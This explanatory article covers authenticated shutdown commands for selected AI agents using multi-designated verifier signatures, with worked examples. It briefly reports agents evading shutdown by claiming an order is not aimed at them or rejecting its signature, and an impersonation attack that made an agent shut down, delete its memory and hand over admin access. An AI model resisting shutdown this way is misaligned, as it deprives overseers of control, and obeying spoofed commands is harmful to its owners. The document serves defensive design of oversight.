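# Authenticated shutdown commands for selected AI agents: what multi-designated verifier signatures offer, and what fails when a verifier is compromised

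## What a shutdown command to selected agents must do

An authenticated shutdown command is an order to stop that carries proof of who issued it, which the receiving program can check before it obeys. Companies that run large numbers of AI agents (AI models joined to programs that let them use tools, send messages and change files) need such commands when some agents must stop while others keep working. The proof could be a multi-designated verifier signature, or MDVS. Anyone can check an ordinary digital signature, but only verifiers chosen by the signer can check an MDVS. These verifiers cannot prove to an outsider that the signer signed, because they could have made an identical-looking signature themselves.

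Much of the recent research on MDVS is about private group chats, and no published system appears to use MDVS to stop AI agents. The closest is *IoT-REX* (Watanabe, Yanai and Shikata, 2023), a design that uses a simplified relative of MDVS to stop infected internet-connected devices, such as cameras and sensors. *Multi-Designated Detector Watermarking for Language Models* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) applies MDVS to language models, but to hide a mark in the model's text that only chosen detectors can find. Two Internet-Drafts include stop commands for AI systems. Anyone may submit such drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and they have no official standing. Howlett (2026) gives example emergency-stop commands, including one that terminates a single instance, and Aylward (2026) has a section on kill switches. The theorems about MDVS come from papers on other settings, which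 do not extend them to stopping agents, so applying them here is an extrapolation.

### A million agents, a thousand to stop

Suppose that a developer has 1,000,000 agents running and learns that 1,000 of them have loaded a malicious plug-in. Those 1,000 must stop, but the other 999,000 should keep running because they are doing useful work for customers. The developer holds the signing key and issues the command. An agent is one running instance of a model and the program around it. A host is the machines and software an agent runs on, plus their operator, which may be the developer, a cloud company or a customer.

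In the model that Watanabe and colleagues use for devices, an attacker can read, delay and alter any message on the network and insert new ones. The attacker wants one of three outcomes: an addressed device fails to carry out the command, an addressed device carries out a different command, or a device outside the addressed set obeys. The same three outcomes apply to agents. *Broadcast authentication scheme for Internet of things (IoT) system*, a 2023 technical report from the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU-T), adds that the attacker may have stolen some devices' checking keys. With agents, stolen keys are the normal case to plan for, because the 1,000 are already under suspicion.

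The program that runs the model should check a shutdown command, rather than the model itself. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that a model's output becomes an action only when the program around it executes that output, and that this program is conventional software. It can therefore verify a signature in the usual way and halt the model whatever the model writes. A model left to decide for itself may make excuses to keep running. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing how agents respond to shutdown orders, has separate categories for agents that decide the order is not aimed at them and agents that refuse on the grounds that the signature is invalid. The test uses code, rather than the agent's account, to determine whether the signature was invalid.

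A command has four fields: an action, an address, a sequence number and an expiry time. In the example it might read "stop; these 1,000 identifiers; command number 58; void after 14:05 UTC". *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) instead proposes a plain-text halt line, which a server appends to output that an agent is already reading. The line carries a reason, a web reference and an identifier, but no expiry time. It also has no address, so every agent that reads it is supposed to stop, and no signature, so anyone who can write into an agent's input can produce it. The line may suit a server owner who wants automated visitors to leave, but it does not suit a developer who has to stop only 1,000 agents out of a million.

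### The cryptographic tools

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, typically 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output, so the string can stand in for the data. A secret key is a long random number that its holder keeps private. In public-key cryptography, each secret key has a matching public key, which the holder can publish because nobody can feasibly work out the secret key from it.

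Encryption hides a message from everyone who lacks the decryption key, but by itself it does not show who wrote the message. An attacker can encrypt a forged shutdown command with an agent's public key as easily as the developer can encrypt a real one.

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short check value that the sender computes from the message and a secret key shared with the receiver. The receiver recomputes the value and compares it with the one sent. Either side could have produced it, so a MAC establishes that "this message comes from S or R", the sender or the receiver, as *Stronger Security and Constructions of Multi-Designated Verifier Signatures*, by Damgård, Haagh and colleagues, puts it. Between two parties that is enough, since the receiver knows that it did not write the message. If a million agents all share one key, however, any of them, or a thief who takes the key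 from any of them, can issue shutdown orders to all the rest. If each agent has its own key, the developer must compute a separate MAC for every addressee, and faulty or dishonest software at the developer's end can send a valid MAC to some agents and an invalid one to others.

With an ordinary digital signature, the developer signs with a secret key and agents check the signature with a public key, which cannot be used to sign. Under the standard security definition, an attacker who can obtain signatures on any messages it chooses must still have only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new one. Agent messaging already uses such signatures. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, notes that signed agent cards and signed web requests prove who sent a message but not that its contents are true. This limitation hardly matters for a shutdown order, because the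 order makes no factual claim.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a prover can show that they know the secret key for a given public key. A standard way to build a signature for a single chosen verifier starts from such a proof.

### The requirements

The first requirement is authenticity, meaning that an agent should stop only if the developer really issued the order. Otherwise a stranger can switch agents off, as happened in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), where researchers attacked live agents. One researcher changed a Discord display name to match that of an agent's owner and opened a new private channel. The agent complied with a request to shut down, deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative access. It had refused in the old channel because it could see there that the user ID was wrong. *Ring-0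 by Default* (2026), which compares agents to operating systems, describes the underlying weakness that a sender label is only text, which an attacker can imitate. Authenticity must also survive the theft of other agents' keys, so that an attacker who has copied everything in one compromised agent's memory cannot use it to stop a healthy agent.

A genuine order can still reach the wrong agents, so the command must also be addressed correctly. If it is not, some of the 1,000 keep running or some of the 999,000 stop. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company withdrew both from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. No signature would have supplied that information about users, but a developer whose commands cannot single out agents would face the same choice between stopping all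 of them and stopping none.

Consistency means that if one honest addressee accepts a command, all honest addressees accept it. Without it, 600 of the 1,000 agents might stop while 400 reject the command as invalid, and a developer who gets replies from a few of the 600 would conclude that all 1,000 had stopped. Watanabe and colleagues want consistency because collecting replies from every device is often impractical, and consistency lets the manager check one device and infer whether the others accepted the command. The inference holds only if all the devices received the same data, which is a large assumption for agents spread over many hosts.

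A shutdown command can also provide recipient anonymity, meaning that it does not reveal which agents it addresses. ITU-T treats this as optional and allows the command to reveal only the number of addressees. Its example is a factory that wants to shut down infected machines without alerting the attacker or a malicious insider. Similarly, suppose an attacker controls 1,500 AI agents and the developer has found 1,000 of them. If the attacker can read the list of addressees, they learn which 500 are still undetected.

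Non-transferability means that addressees cannot prove to an outsider that the developer signed the order. Damgård and colleagues motivate it with a government whistleblower, who must convince reporters without giving them evidence that could expose her. If a shutdown order lacked this property, a recipient could publish checkable proof that the developer had to stop a thousand agents. The case for protecting a developer from such disclosure is far from obvious.

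Small size and quick checking matter most on battery-powered devices with slow radio links, where a command might not fit the channel, or might take so long to send and check that the device stops late. Watanabe and colleagues therefore ask that the command not grow in proportion to the number of addressees. This requirement matters less for agents than the device literature would suggest, because an agent in a data centre has a fast connection, and checking one signature takes very little computation compared with running a model.

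The last two requirements are freshness and delivery, and a signature alone provides neither. Freshness prevents replay, in which an attacker records a genuine stop command, waits until the developer has repaired and restarted the 1,000 agents, and sends the command again. Its signature is still valid. The command's sequence number and expiry time let an agent reject the replay, and the signature keeps the attacker from altering them. But these checks work only if the agent has stored the last number it accepted and can tell the current time. If the host restores an agent from an old backup, the agent loses that number. *Ring-0 by Default* lists the lack of a trusted time source among the open problems of current agents.

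Delivery fails when the order never arrives, or arrives but does not take effect. ITU-T assumes an attacker who does not remove messages from the channel or jam it. A hostile host can still drop the command, and the agent cannot check an order it never received. Even an accepted command may not take effect in time. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which deals with the programs that run models, describes a stop as competing with running tools, retries and helper agents. If the program looks for a stop only once per step, a tool can start before the program notices the stop. Looking before every tool start and every new request closes that gap but requires more checks. Work already running in the background may continue. *Ring-0 by Default* mentions a similar problem, in which a task's identifier names a wrapper instead of the process inside it, so the system reports a stop while the process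 keeps running.

### The baseline: an ordinary signature on the list

The obvious solution is for the developer to sign the list of addressees together with the command. Watanabe and colleagues call this the trivial construction and measure their own scheme against it. Before deployment, the developer generates a key pair and builds the public key into every agent's program. To stop the 1,000 agents, which form the designated set D, it then proceeds as follows:

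1. It writes out the identifiers in D and joins them to the rest of the command, m, which contains the action, the sequence number and the expiry time.
2. It computes the signature σ = Sign(sk, D ‖ m), where sk is the secret signing key and ‖ means "followed by".
3. It broadcasts m, D and σ to all 1,000,000 agents.
4. Each agent checks σ against D ‖ m with the public key, looks for its own identifier in D, and checks the sequence number and the expiry time. It stops if everything passes. Otherwise it carries on.

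Signing the list D and the command m as one message gives correct addressing. If the developer signed only m and attached the list separately, an attacker could swap in another list and redirect a genuine order. Watanabe and colleagues state as a theorem that the construction is correct, unforgeable and consistent whenever the underlying signature meets the standard security definition. It is consistent because all agents run the same check with the same public key on the same bytes, so they cannot disagree about whether the signature is valid.

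The agents hold no secret for verifying shutdown commands. An attacker who copies an agent's entire memory gets a public key, which does not help forge commands. Any scheme that gives agents secret keys lacks this advantage.

Listing the addressees takes |D| · log₂|I| bits, plus the signature, where |D| is the number of addressees and I is the set of possible identifiers. With 64-bit identifiers and a 512-bit signature, addressing 1,000 agents takes 64,512 bits, or about 8 kilobytes. Twenty-bit identifiers are enough for a million agents and reduce the total to 20,512 bits, about 2.6 kilobytes. The developer could instead send one bit for every agent in the fleet, set to 1 for "stop". For a fleet of a million, this takes about 125 kilobytes however many agents are addressed, which is shorter than a list of 20-bit identifiers once the developer wants to stop more than 50,000 agents. Sending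 the 8-kilobyte version to all million agents takes about 8 gigabytes of traffic in total.

A developer with a direct connection to each agent might send 1,000 separately signed orders instead of a broadcast. Each order is tiny, and no addressee sees the others' identifiers. But separate orders don't guarantee consistency, because the developer's software could send a good order to one agent and a defective one to another. Anyone watching the network can also see which agents received a message.

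The signed list provides neither recipient anonymity nor non-transferability. D is sent unencrypted, so anyone who intercepts the order can read it. Compressing or scrambling the list would not help as long as agents check it using only public information, because an outsider could run the same check on every identifier and see which ones pass, as Watanabe and colleagues observe of their own scheme. Encrypting the whole package hides it from outsiders, but each addressee then needs a secret key to open it and can read the full list after decrypting it. An addressee can also give the decrypted order to a journalist or a court, and the signature will convince anyone who checks it.

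An MDVS removes that last possibility, and some versions also hide the addressees. But every agent has to hold its own secret, which an attacker can steal. The question is whether the added properties help a developer who orders a shutdown enough to justify that risk and any increase in signature size and checking time.

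## Signatures that convince only one verifier

A designated verifier signature (DVS) is the one-verifier case of an MDVS. *Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications* (Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo, 1996) starts from a problem in software sales. A vendor signs its programs so that customers can check them for tampering, but it wants only paying customers to be able to check. An older tool, the undeniable signature, gave the vendor some control, because nobody can check one unless the signer takes part in a short exchange. However, a customer could let hidden onlookers help choose the questions in that exchange, which would then convince the onlookers too. Chaum independently proposed DVS, also in 1996, according to *A Compact Post-quantum Strong Designated Verifier Signature Scheme from Isogenies* (Renan, Gao and LeGrow, 2025).

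Alice can convince Bob, and only Bob, that a statement θ is true by proving the weaker statement "either θ is true, or I know Bob's secret key". Bob knows that he did not make the proof, so he concludes that θ is true. If he shows the proof to Cindy, she learns nothing about θ, because Bob could have made the proof himself.

The proof becomes a signature on a shutdown command when θ is "I am the developer" and the proof is tied to the command. The agent knows that either it or the developer made the signature, and since it did not, it concludes that the developer did. This inference fails if someone else has the agent's key, so Jakobsson and colleagues say that Bob, the verifier, learns either that θ is true or that his key has leaked.

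### The either-or proof, step by step

The arithmetic takes place modulo a large prime p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p. The number g is public, and its powers modulo p repeat every q steps, where q is also prime. A secret key is a number x, and the matching public key is y = g^x mod p. For large p and q, nobody can feasibly work out x from y. The signer has the keys x_S and y_S, and the verifier has x_V and y_V.

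To prove knowledge of a secret x whose public key is y = g^x, a prover picks a random k and commits to A = g^k. A challenger replies with a random number e, and the prover responds with z = k + e·x mod q. Anyone can check that g^z = A·y^e. The prover must commit to A before seeing e, because a cheat who already knows e can pick z at random and compute A = g^z / y^e, which passes the check without knowledge of x.

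An either-or proof puts this cheat to use. It has one branch for each secret, and the prover may choose one of the two challenges in advance, which lets the prover fake one branch but not both. To sign a message m, the signer does the following:

1. **Commit.** Pick a random k and compute A_S = g^k.
2. **Simulate the verifier's branch.** Pick e_V and z_V at random and compute A_V = g^(z_V) / y_V^(e_V).
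3. **Hash.** Compute e = H(m, y_S, y_V, A_S, A_V), as a number modulo q.
4. **Split the challenge.** Set e_S = e − e_V mod q.
5. **Respond.** Compute z_S = k + e_S·x_S mod q.

The signature consists of the two commitments, the two challenges and the two responses. The verifier checks three equations: g^(z_S) = A_S·y_S^(e_S), g^(z_V) = A_V·y_V^(e_V), and e_S + e_V = H(m, y_S, y_V, A_S, A_V) mod q.

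The hash supplies the challenge e in place of a live challenger. Because e depends on both commitments, the signer cannot know it until they are fixed. Someone who knows neither secret would have to fake both branches by choosing both challenges before seeing the hash, and this works only if the two challenges add up to e. The chance of that is 1 in q per attempt, which is negligible when q has 256 bits.

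### A worked example

This example uses p = 23 and g = 2. The powers of 2 modulo 23 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, and then they repeat, so q = 11. The developer's secret is 3, and its public key is 2^3 = 8. The agent's secret is 7, and its public key is 2^7 mod 23 = 13. With numbers this small, anyone can read the secrets off the list of powers, so the example shows only how the arithmetic works.

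To sign "stop", the developer picks k = 4 and computes A_S = 2^4 = 16. For the agent's branch, it picks e_V = 2 and z_V = 9, so A_V = 2^9 / 13^2 = 6/8 = 18. (Dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 3, because 8·3 = 24, which is 1 modulo 23.) Suppose the hash is 10. Then e_S = 10 − 2 = 8, and z_S = 4 + 8·3 = 28, which is 6 modulo 11.

The agent can simulate a developer's signature on a different command, "resume". It knows its own secret key, 7, but not the developer's, 3, so it computes its own branch honestly and fakes the developer's. It picks k = 10 and gets A_V = 2^10 = 12. It then picks e_S = 5 and z_S = 2, which gives A_S = 2^2 / 8^5 = 4/16 = 6. Suppose the hash is 8. Then e_V = 8 − 5 = 3, and z_V = 10 + 3·7 = 31, which is 9 modulo 11.

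| | Developer's signature on "stop" | Agent's simulation on "resume" |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments A_S, A_V | 16, 18 | 6, 12 |
| Challenges e_S, e_V | 8, 2 | 5, 3 |
| Responses z_S, z_V | 6, 9 | 2, 9 |
| Check of the developer's branch | 2^6 = 18 and 16·8^8 = 18 | 2^2 = 4 and 6·8^5 = 4 |
| Check of the agent's branch | 2^9 = 6 and 18·13^2 = 6 | 2^9 = 6 and 12·13^3 = 6 |
| Check of the challenges | 8 + 2 = 10 | 5 + 3 = 8 |

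Both pass, and no one can tell from the numbers which branch is fake. The agent could have produced the developer's exact signature on "stop". If it had picked e_S = 8 and z_S = 6 for the developer's branch and k = 6 for its own, it would have got the commitments 16 and 18, the same hash, and z_V = 6 + 2·7 = 20, which is 9 modulo 11. With these keys, each message has exactly 11^3 = 1,331 valid signatures. The developer produces each with probability 1/1,331, and so does the agent.

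### The construction in the 1996 paper

Jakobsson and colleagues got the same either-or effect from a trap-door commitment, a sealed value that its maker cannot change but that the holder of a particular secret can open to any value. To commit to w, the signer picks a random r and publishes c = g^w·y_V^r. Since y_V = g^(x_V), c equals g^(w + x_V·r), so every pair (w, r) with the same w + x_V·r mod q gives the same c. Finding a second pair requires x_V. In the toy example, the pairs (3, 2) and (5, 8) both give c = 18, and the agent can compute one from the other because it knows x_V = 7.

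They used this to prove that an undeniable signature s = m^(x_S) is genuine, meaning that s and the public key y_S have the same exponent:

- The signer picks w, r and t at random and computes c = g^w·y_V^r, G = g^t, M = m^t, h = hash(c, G, M) and d = t + x_S·(h + w) mod q. It sends w, r, G, M and d.
- The verifier recomputes c and h, and checks that G·y_S^(h+w) = g^d and M·s^(h+w) = m^d.

The challenge is h + w. The signer must commit to w in c before learning h, so it cannot control the sum. The verifier can, because it is able to choose w after learning h. It first chooses the challenge β and the response d, computes G and M to fit them, and sets c = g^α for a random α. Once it has h, it opens c to w = β − h, using r = (α − w)/x_V. This works even when s is not genuine.

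The scheme had a flaw, though it did not affect the either-or idea. *An Attack on Not-interactive Designated Verifier Proofs for Undeniable Signatures* (Wang, 2003) showed that a dishonest signer can get the verifier to accept an invalid signature. The hash covers c, G and M but not s, so a cheating signer can fix everything else, compute h, and then solve for a false s that satisfies both checks. The either-or signature above avoids this by hashing the message and both public keys along with the commitments.

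### Real or simulated: the formal game

Cryptographers define non-transferability as a guessing game between a challenger, who runs the scheme, and an adversary, who plays the outsider. In the version that Renan and colleagues use, it goes like this:

1. The challenger generates key pairs (sk_S, pk_S) for the signer and (sk_V, pk_V) for the verifier, and gives the adversary the two public keys.
2. The adversary may ask for real signatures and simulated signatures on any messages, and may ask whether any signature is valid. It then names a message m*.
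3. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads it computes σ* = Sign(sk_S, pk_V, m*), and on tails σ* = Simul(sk_V, pk_S, m*). It hands over σ*.
4. The adversary may ask more questions, and then guesses heads or tails.

The adversary's advantage is |Pr[correct guess] − 1/2|. The scheme is non-transferable if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage, one that shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the keys get longer. For the either-or signature, the advantage is exactly zero because the developer's signatures and the agent's have the same probability distribution.

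The adversary in this game never sees the verifier's secret key, which leaves a gap. Suppose the signer encrypts an ordinary signature to the verifier, and the verifier's simulations are encryptions of something else that also passes the check. An outsider without the key could not tell them apart, so the scheme could satisfy the definition. But the verifier could decrypt a real one and publish the ordinary signature inside. Anyone choosing a designated-verifier scheme should therefore check whether real and simulated signatures still look alike to someone who holds the verifier's key. They do in the either-or signature and in the scheme by Renan and colleagues, who prove that their scheme's real and simulated signatures have identical distributions.

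### A shared key in place of the proof

If both parties have key pairs, a much simpler DVS is possible. The signer raises the verifier's public key to its own secret, the verifier raises the signer's public key to its own secret, and both get the same number, since y_V^(x_S) = g^(x_S·x_V) = y_S^(x_V). With the toy keys, the developer computes 13^3 = 12 and the agent computes 8^7 = 12. With keys of realistic size, nobody who has only the public keys can feasibly compute this number. Both sides derive a MAC key from it, and the "signature" is a MAC on the message.

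*Designated Verifier Signatures for JOSE* (Bastian, Kraus and colleagues, 2025), an Internet-Draft, specifies this method for a common family of formats for signed web data. The signing function computes the shared number, derives a key from it and outputs a MAC made with that key. The verifying function repeats the calculation from the verifier's side and checks that the MACs match. According to the draft, mobile driving licences already use the same combination. The draft also requires the verifier to guard against replay with a fresh key or a one-time number. In a shutdown command, the sequence number and expiry time serve this purpose.

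As with any MAC, the agent can trivially simulate a signature here. But unlike with an ordinary MAC, the developer never has to send each agent a secret, because it needs only the agent's public key.

Anyone who obtains the derived MAC key can sign and verify for that pair of parties without knowing either secret key, a weakness the either-or proof does not have. *Designated Verifier Signature Schemes* (Lipmaa, Wang and Bao, 2005) named the missing property non-delegatability, called it essential, and showed that several earlier schemes lacked it. The usual motivation is voting, where a voter should not be able to hand over the right to sign. It's less clear that a developer should care. It might even be useful to give an on-call engineer the MAC key for one agent, so that the engineer could stop that agent without the developer's signing key. But the engineer could also forge every other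 kind of command to that agent.

### The strong variant: outsiders cannot test the signature

Anyone can check an either-or signature, because the three equations use only public keys. An outsider who intercepts one therefore learns that either the developer or one particular agent made it. This is usually weak evidence of which one signed, but Jakobsson and colleagues point out in an appendix that it becomes strong evidence against Alice if everyone believes Bob is too honest to forge anything.

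AI agents could easily be in Bob's position. The program around the model needs code to check commands, but a developer has little reason to include code that simulates them. An outsider who believes that an agent runs the unmodified standard program would conclude that a valid signature came from the developer.

A strong DVS prevents outsiders from checking the signature. The 1996 appendix achieves this by encrypting the proof with the verifier's public key, using fresh randomness each time. An interceptor cannot tell the result from a random string of the same length, so it is useless as evidence. *An Efficient Strong Designated Verifier Signature Scheme* (Saeednia, Kremer and Markowitch, 2003) removed the encryption step by making the verifier's secret key part of the check. The MAC form also works this way. Neither approach helps if a verifier with a reputation for honesty publishes what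 it received along with the means to check it.

Later papers define the strong variant as privacy of the signer's identity, using another guessing game, this time with two possible signers and one verifier. The adversary chooses a message, the challenger signs it with the key of a signer picked by coin flip, and the adversary guesses which signer it was. The adversary may request simulated signatures, and may have any signature checked for validity except the one it has to identify.

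The definitions differ on whether the adversary gets the signers' secret keys. Renan and colleagues give it only the public keys, while *LaSDVS* (Poddar, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) gives it the secret keys too. This difference matters if a signing key leaks. In the scheme by Renan and colleagues, as in the MAC form, the signer can check its own signatures with its secret key. Someone who steals the developer's signing key could therefore search recorded traffic for shutdown commands with valid signatures. *Simple and Provable Secure Strong Designated Verifier Signature Schemes* (Tso, Okamoto and Okamoto, 2005) offers a scheme that prevents this but requires the signer to publish one more parameter.

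### Why the verifier must know its own key

Everything above relies on the verifier's ability to simulate the proof. If Bob can convince Cindy that he does not know his own secret key, she will conclude that he could not have made the proof and that Alice did, so the signature becomes transferable. Alice sees nothing unusual, since she signs with Bob's public key as always.

In the toy example, suppose the agent's host had registered the public key 13 without knowing the secret key 7. The agent could still check the three equations, which need no secret. But it could not complete its own branch, so every valid signature under the keys 8 and 13 would have to come from the developer. This would harm only the developer, who would wrongly believe its commands were deniable.

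Jakobsson and colleagues describe two ways for Bob to convince Cindy that he cannot simulate alone. He can show her that he produced his public key without using a secret key, for example by hashing a newspaper headline into a valid key. Or they can generate the key together, each keeping half of the secret key. With the toy keys, Bob might hold 2 and Cindy 5, which add up to 7, while the public key is 2^2·2^5 = 13. The second method works as long as Cindy keeps her half to herself.

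Bob can rule out the headline trick by proving to Alice that he knows his secret key before she sends him anything. Alternatively, Alice can encrypt her proof so that anyone who can read it can also simulate it. The split key is harder to rule out, because Bob and Cindy can pass a test of knowledge by working out the answer together. Jakobsson and colleagues therefore want Bob to prove knowledge of his key to the authority that certifies it, in a setting where he cannot communicate with anyone else, such as on a smart card. Failing that, Bob gives the authority his secret key and trusts it not to share the key. A developer that generates and installs each agent's key does not need these tests at registration, but would need them for a key that a customer's host generates.

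Their threat model also leaves out two attacks that seem far-fetched when the verifiers are people. In the "suicide attack", Bob gives Cindy his secret key and then destroys himself, leaving her as the only one who could have forged later messages. In the "demon attack", Cindy locks Bob up and controls everything he computes and sends. They reasonably say that such an attacker has already won. But both attacks are routine operations for software. A host can copy an agent's key and delete the agent, or run the agent in isolation and log every step. Non-transferability against the agent's own host is therefore much weaker than one would expect from the theorems.

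Secure hardware makes this worse. Some processors have a protected area that other software on the machine cannot alter and that can sign statements about the program running inside it. *Circumventing Cryptographic Deniability with Remote Attestation* (Gunn, Vieitez Parra and Asokan, 2019) shows that running the receiving end of the Signal messaging protocol in Intel's version of this hardware produces transcripts that prove to outsiders what the sender wrote. The sender cannot detect it. The technique fails against protocols in which the receiver's key is enough to forge messages, as it is in a DVS, if the key was ever outside the protected area. But if the key has only ever existed inside, alongside a program that checks signatures and never simulates them, an outsider can rule out the receiver as the forger.

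Testing whether the verifier knows its key doesn't detect this, because the protected program has the key and can prove it. Deniability depends on whether anyone is free to use the key for a simulation. Gunn and colleagues propose that the receiver's device use the same hardware to assure the sender that the key also exists outside the protected area. This works against an attacker who can change only the device's software. A developer would then have to leave agents' verifier keys where they are easier to steal, only to keep its commands deniable.

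## Signatures for a chosen set of verifiers

A designated verifier signature convinces one agent, but the developer in the running example has to convince 1,000. At the Crypto conference in 2003, Desmedt raised the problem of designating a set of verifiers. Laguillaumie and Vergnaud responded in *Multi-designated Verifiers Signatures* (2004) with a formal definition and two schemes. One works for exactly two verifiers and hides the signer's identity from outsiders. The other builds on ring signatures, which prove that someone in a listed group signed a message without revealing who.

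The natural ring for a shutdown command has 1,001 members: the developer and the 1,000 addressees. Outsiders cannot tell which member signed, so the developer can deny signing. But the addressees can't tell either. An agent that receives "stop" can rule itself out as the signer, but not the other 999 agents. Maurer, Portmann and Rito (2021), in *Giving an Adversary Guarantees*, point out that ring signatures used this way work only for a single receiver, and that several earlier MDVS papers overlooked this problem.

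Early schemes also offered limited deniability, because nearly all of them required every verifier to help simulate a signature. Damgård and colleagues illustrate this with their whistleblower, who writes to three reporters. Two of them show her signature to the colleague she accused. If he knows that the third reporter was undercover and unreachable at the time, he can conclude that the signature is real. With 1,000 agents as verifiers, a log showing that one of them was offline at the time would be enough to show that a command's signature was real.

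Damgård and colleagues proposed stronger definitions in 2020, which later papers have largely adopted. In their version, an MDVS consists of six algorithms:

| Algorithm | What it does | Use in a shutdown system |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Creates public parameters and, in some schemes, a master secret key | The developer runs it once, before deployment |
| SignKeyGen | Creates a signer's public key spk and secret key ssk | The developer keeps ssk and builds spk into every agent |
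| VerKeyGen | Creates a verifier's public key vpk and secret key vsk | Each of the million agents gets its own vsk |
| Sign | Turns ssk, the public keys of the set D and a message m into a signature σ | The developer signs the command for the 1,000 addressees |
| Verify | Takes spk, one verifier's vsk, the public keys of D, m and σ, and outputs 1 (accept) or 0 (reject) | Each addressee checks the command |
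| Sim | Turns spk, the public keys of D, the secret keys of a subset C of D, and m into a fake signature | Nobody needs to run it, but the developer can deny a command only because someone could |

Verify takes the public keys of all the addressees as input, so each agent has to know who the other addressees are. The developer therefore still has to send the list D, as with an ordinary signature. Each agent also needs the other 999 public keys, either from a directory or as part of the command.

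### What the definitions guarantee

Correctness means that every addressee accepts an honestly made signature. The other properties are games in which an attacker may request keys and signatures.

Consistency is defined by a game in which the attacker may have the signing key and the secret keys of all but two verifiers. The attacker wins by making a signature that one of those two accepts and the other rejects. If a scheme is consistent, even faulty or hostile software at the developer's end cannot issue a stop command that 600 honest addressees accept and 400 reject. The guarantee cannot extend to compromised agents, because one can simulate a signature that it accepts and the others reject. It also covers only the signature check, so two agents whose clocks differ could still disagree about whether a command has expired.

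In the game that defines strong unforgeability, the attacker may obtain signatures on messages of its choice and the secret keys of every addressee but one. It wins if the remaining addressee accepts a signature that the developer never made for that message and set D. An attacker that has stolen 999 agents' keys therefore cannot send a false "stop" to the thousandth. It also cannot redirect a genuine command to other agents, because changing D counts as a forgery. Nearly all earlier schemes offered only weak unforgeability, which assumes that the attacker has no verifier keys.

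The off-the-record game extends the real-or-simulated game from one verifier to many. The attacker chooses a message, a set D of verifiers and a colluding subset C, and may see the secret keys of everyone in C. Damgård and colleagues require that, for any choice of C, the attacker still cannot tell a real signature from one that C simulated. A single agent could then have faked the command, so it no longer matters which agents were offline.

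This deniability has a limit, because strong unforgeability requires honest addressees outside C to reject the fake. If an outsider gets the signature from C and then forces an addressee outside C to give up its secret key, the outsider can run Verify with that key to see whether the signature is real. Handing over a false key doesn't help, because the outsider can test the key on commands it already knows are genuine. The definition therefore assumes that the outsider never gets the key of an addressee outside C. Combining deniability with strong unforgeability also forces the signature to grow with the number of addressees.

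Privacy of identities is an optional property. In its definition, the attacker names two signers and two equally large sets of verifiers, receives a signature from one signer to one set, and guesses which signer and set were used. The attacker is not allowed to have the secret key of any verifier in either set. This is a serious restriction for a shutdown command. In the earlier example, an attacker controls 1,500 agents and the developer addresses the 1,000 it has found. The attacker has the addressees' keys, so the definition does not guarantee that the list is hidden from it.

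A scheme can pass each of these games and still behave unexpectedly as part of a larger system. Maurer and colleagues addressed this with a composable definition, which describes an ideal communication channel and requires a proof that nobody can distinguish the real system from it. Existing composable frameworks only limit what dishonest parties can do, but deniability requires that dishonest verifiers be able to forge. Maurer and colleagues therefore describe two ideal worlds, and a secure MDVS must match both. In the first, honest verifiers accept only what the signer sent. In the second, dishonest verifiers who run a forging algorithm can write to the same channel as the signer, so an outsider who reads a message cannot tell who wrote it.

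Maurer and colleagues proved that the 2020 definitions are enough to achieve this and that earlier ones were not. But they also found the off-the-record game stricter than necessary. Suppose a scheme adds to every signature a bit that Verify ignores. The game forbids the attacker to ask a verifier about the signature it received, but the attacker can flip the extra bit and ask about the altered copy. The answer reveals whether the original was real. The scheme therefore fails the game, although they argue that the ability to make such copies violates none of the properties an MDVS should have.

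### Simple ideas that fail

MACs alone fail for the reasons given earlier: a shared key lets any agent forge commands to the others, and separate keys lose consistency.

Adding more branches to the either-or proof for one verifier, so that it says "I know the developer's secret key, or agent 1's, or agent 2's", and so on up to agent 1,000, has the same flaw as the large ring. Agent 7 can complete its own branch honestly, fake the other 1,000 branches and send the result to agent 8. Agent 8 knows only that somebody else made the proof.

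The developer could instead prove "I know the developer's secret key, or I know the secret keys of all 1,000 agents". Agent 8 would have good reason to believe the command, because nobody could have completed the second branch without its key. The proof would also be consistent, since everyone can check it with public keys. But a simulation would again require all 1,000 agents, so if even one agent clearly took no part, the signature would be evidence that the developer signed the command.

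### One signature per agent, all real or all simulated

Damgård and colleagues start with a separate DVS for each addressee. To get consistency, the signer must add a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures are either all real or all simulated. Proving that all 1,000 signatures are valid would ruin deniability, because a few colluding agents cannot make valid signatures for the others.

This requires a DVS whose maker can prove whether it is real or simulated. In the version built from generic tools, the developer and agent j derive a shared key k_j from their key pairs, as in the MAC-based DVS. The signature for agent j is a random-looking tag t together with a MAC on (m, t) under k_j. There are three ways to make such a pair:

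- The developer picks t at random and computes the MAC. It can prove that it used the key that follows from its own secret key and the agent's public key.
- Agent j computes t from a second secret, which it committed to in its public key, and then computes a correct MAC. The pair passes its own check, and the agent can prove that t came from the second secret.
- Anyone can expand a short random seed into two strings of the right length. They look normal to an outsider but fail the agent's check. The maker can prove that it knows the seed.

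To sign a command, the developer does the following:

1. It makes a real pair for each of the 1,000 agents, along with a proof that the pair is real.
2. It makes one combined zero-knowledge proof that it has either 1,000 proofs of "real" or 1,000 proofs of "simulated", without revealing which.
3. It sends the pairs and the combined proof. It keeps the individual proofs secret, since they would show that the command is real.

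Agent j accepts if the combined proof is valid and its own MAC is correct. A pair expanded from a seed would fail the MAC check, and only agent j could have made a pair from its second secret, so its pair must be real. The combined proof then guarantees that the other 999 pairs are real too, so every honest addressee will accept.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 try to fake a command. They make their own pairs with their second secrets, expand the other 998 from seeds, and prove that all 1,000 are simulated. An outsider who has both agents' keys sees two correct MACs and 998 pairs that it cannot test. Agent 3 sees an incorrect MAC and rejects the command.

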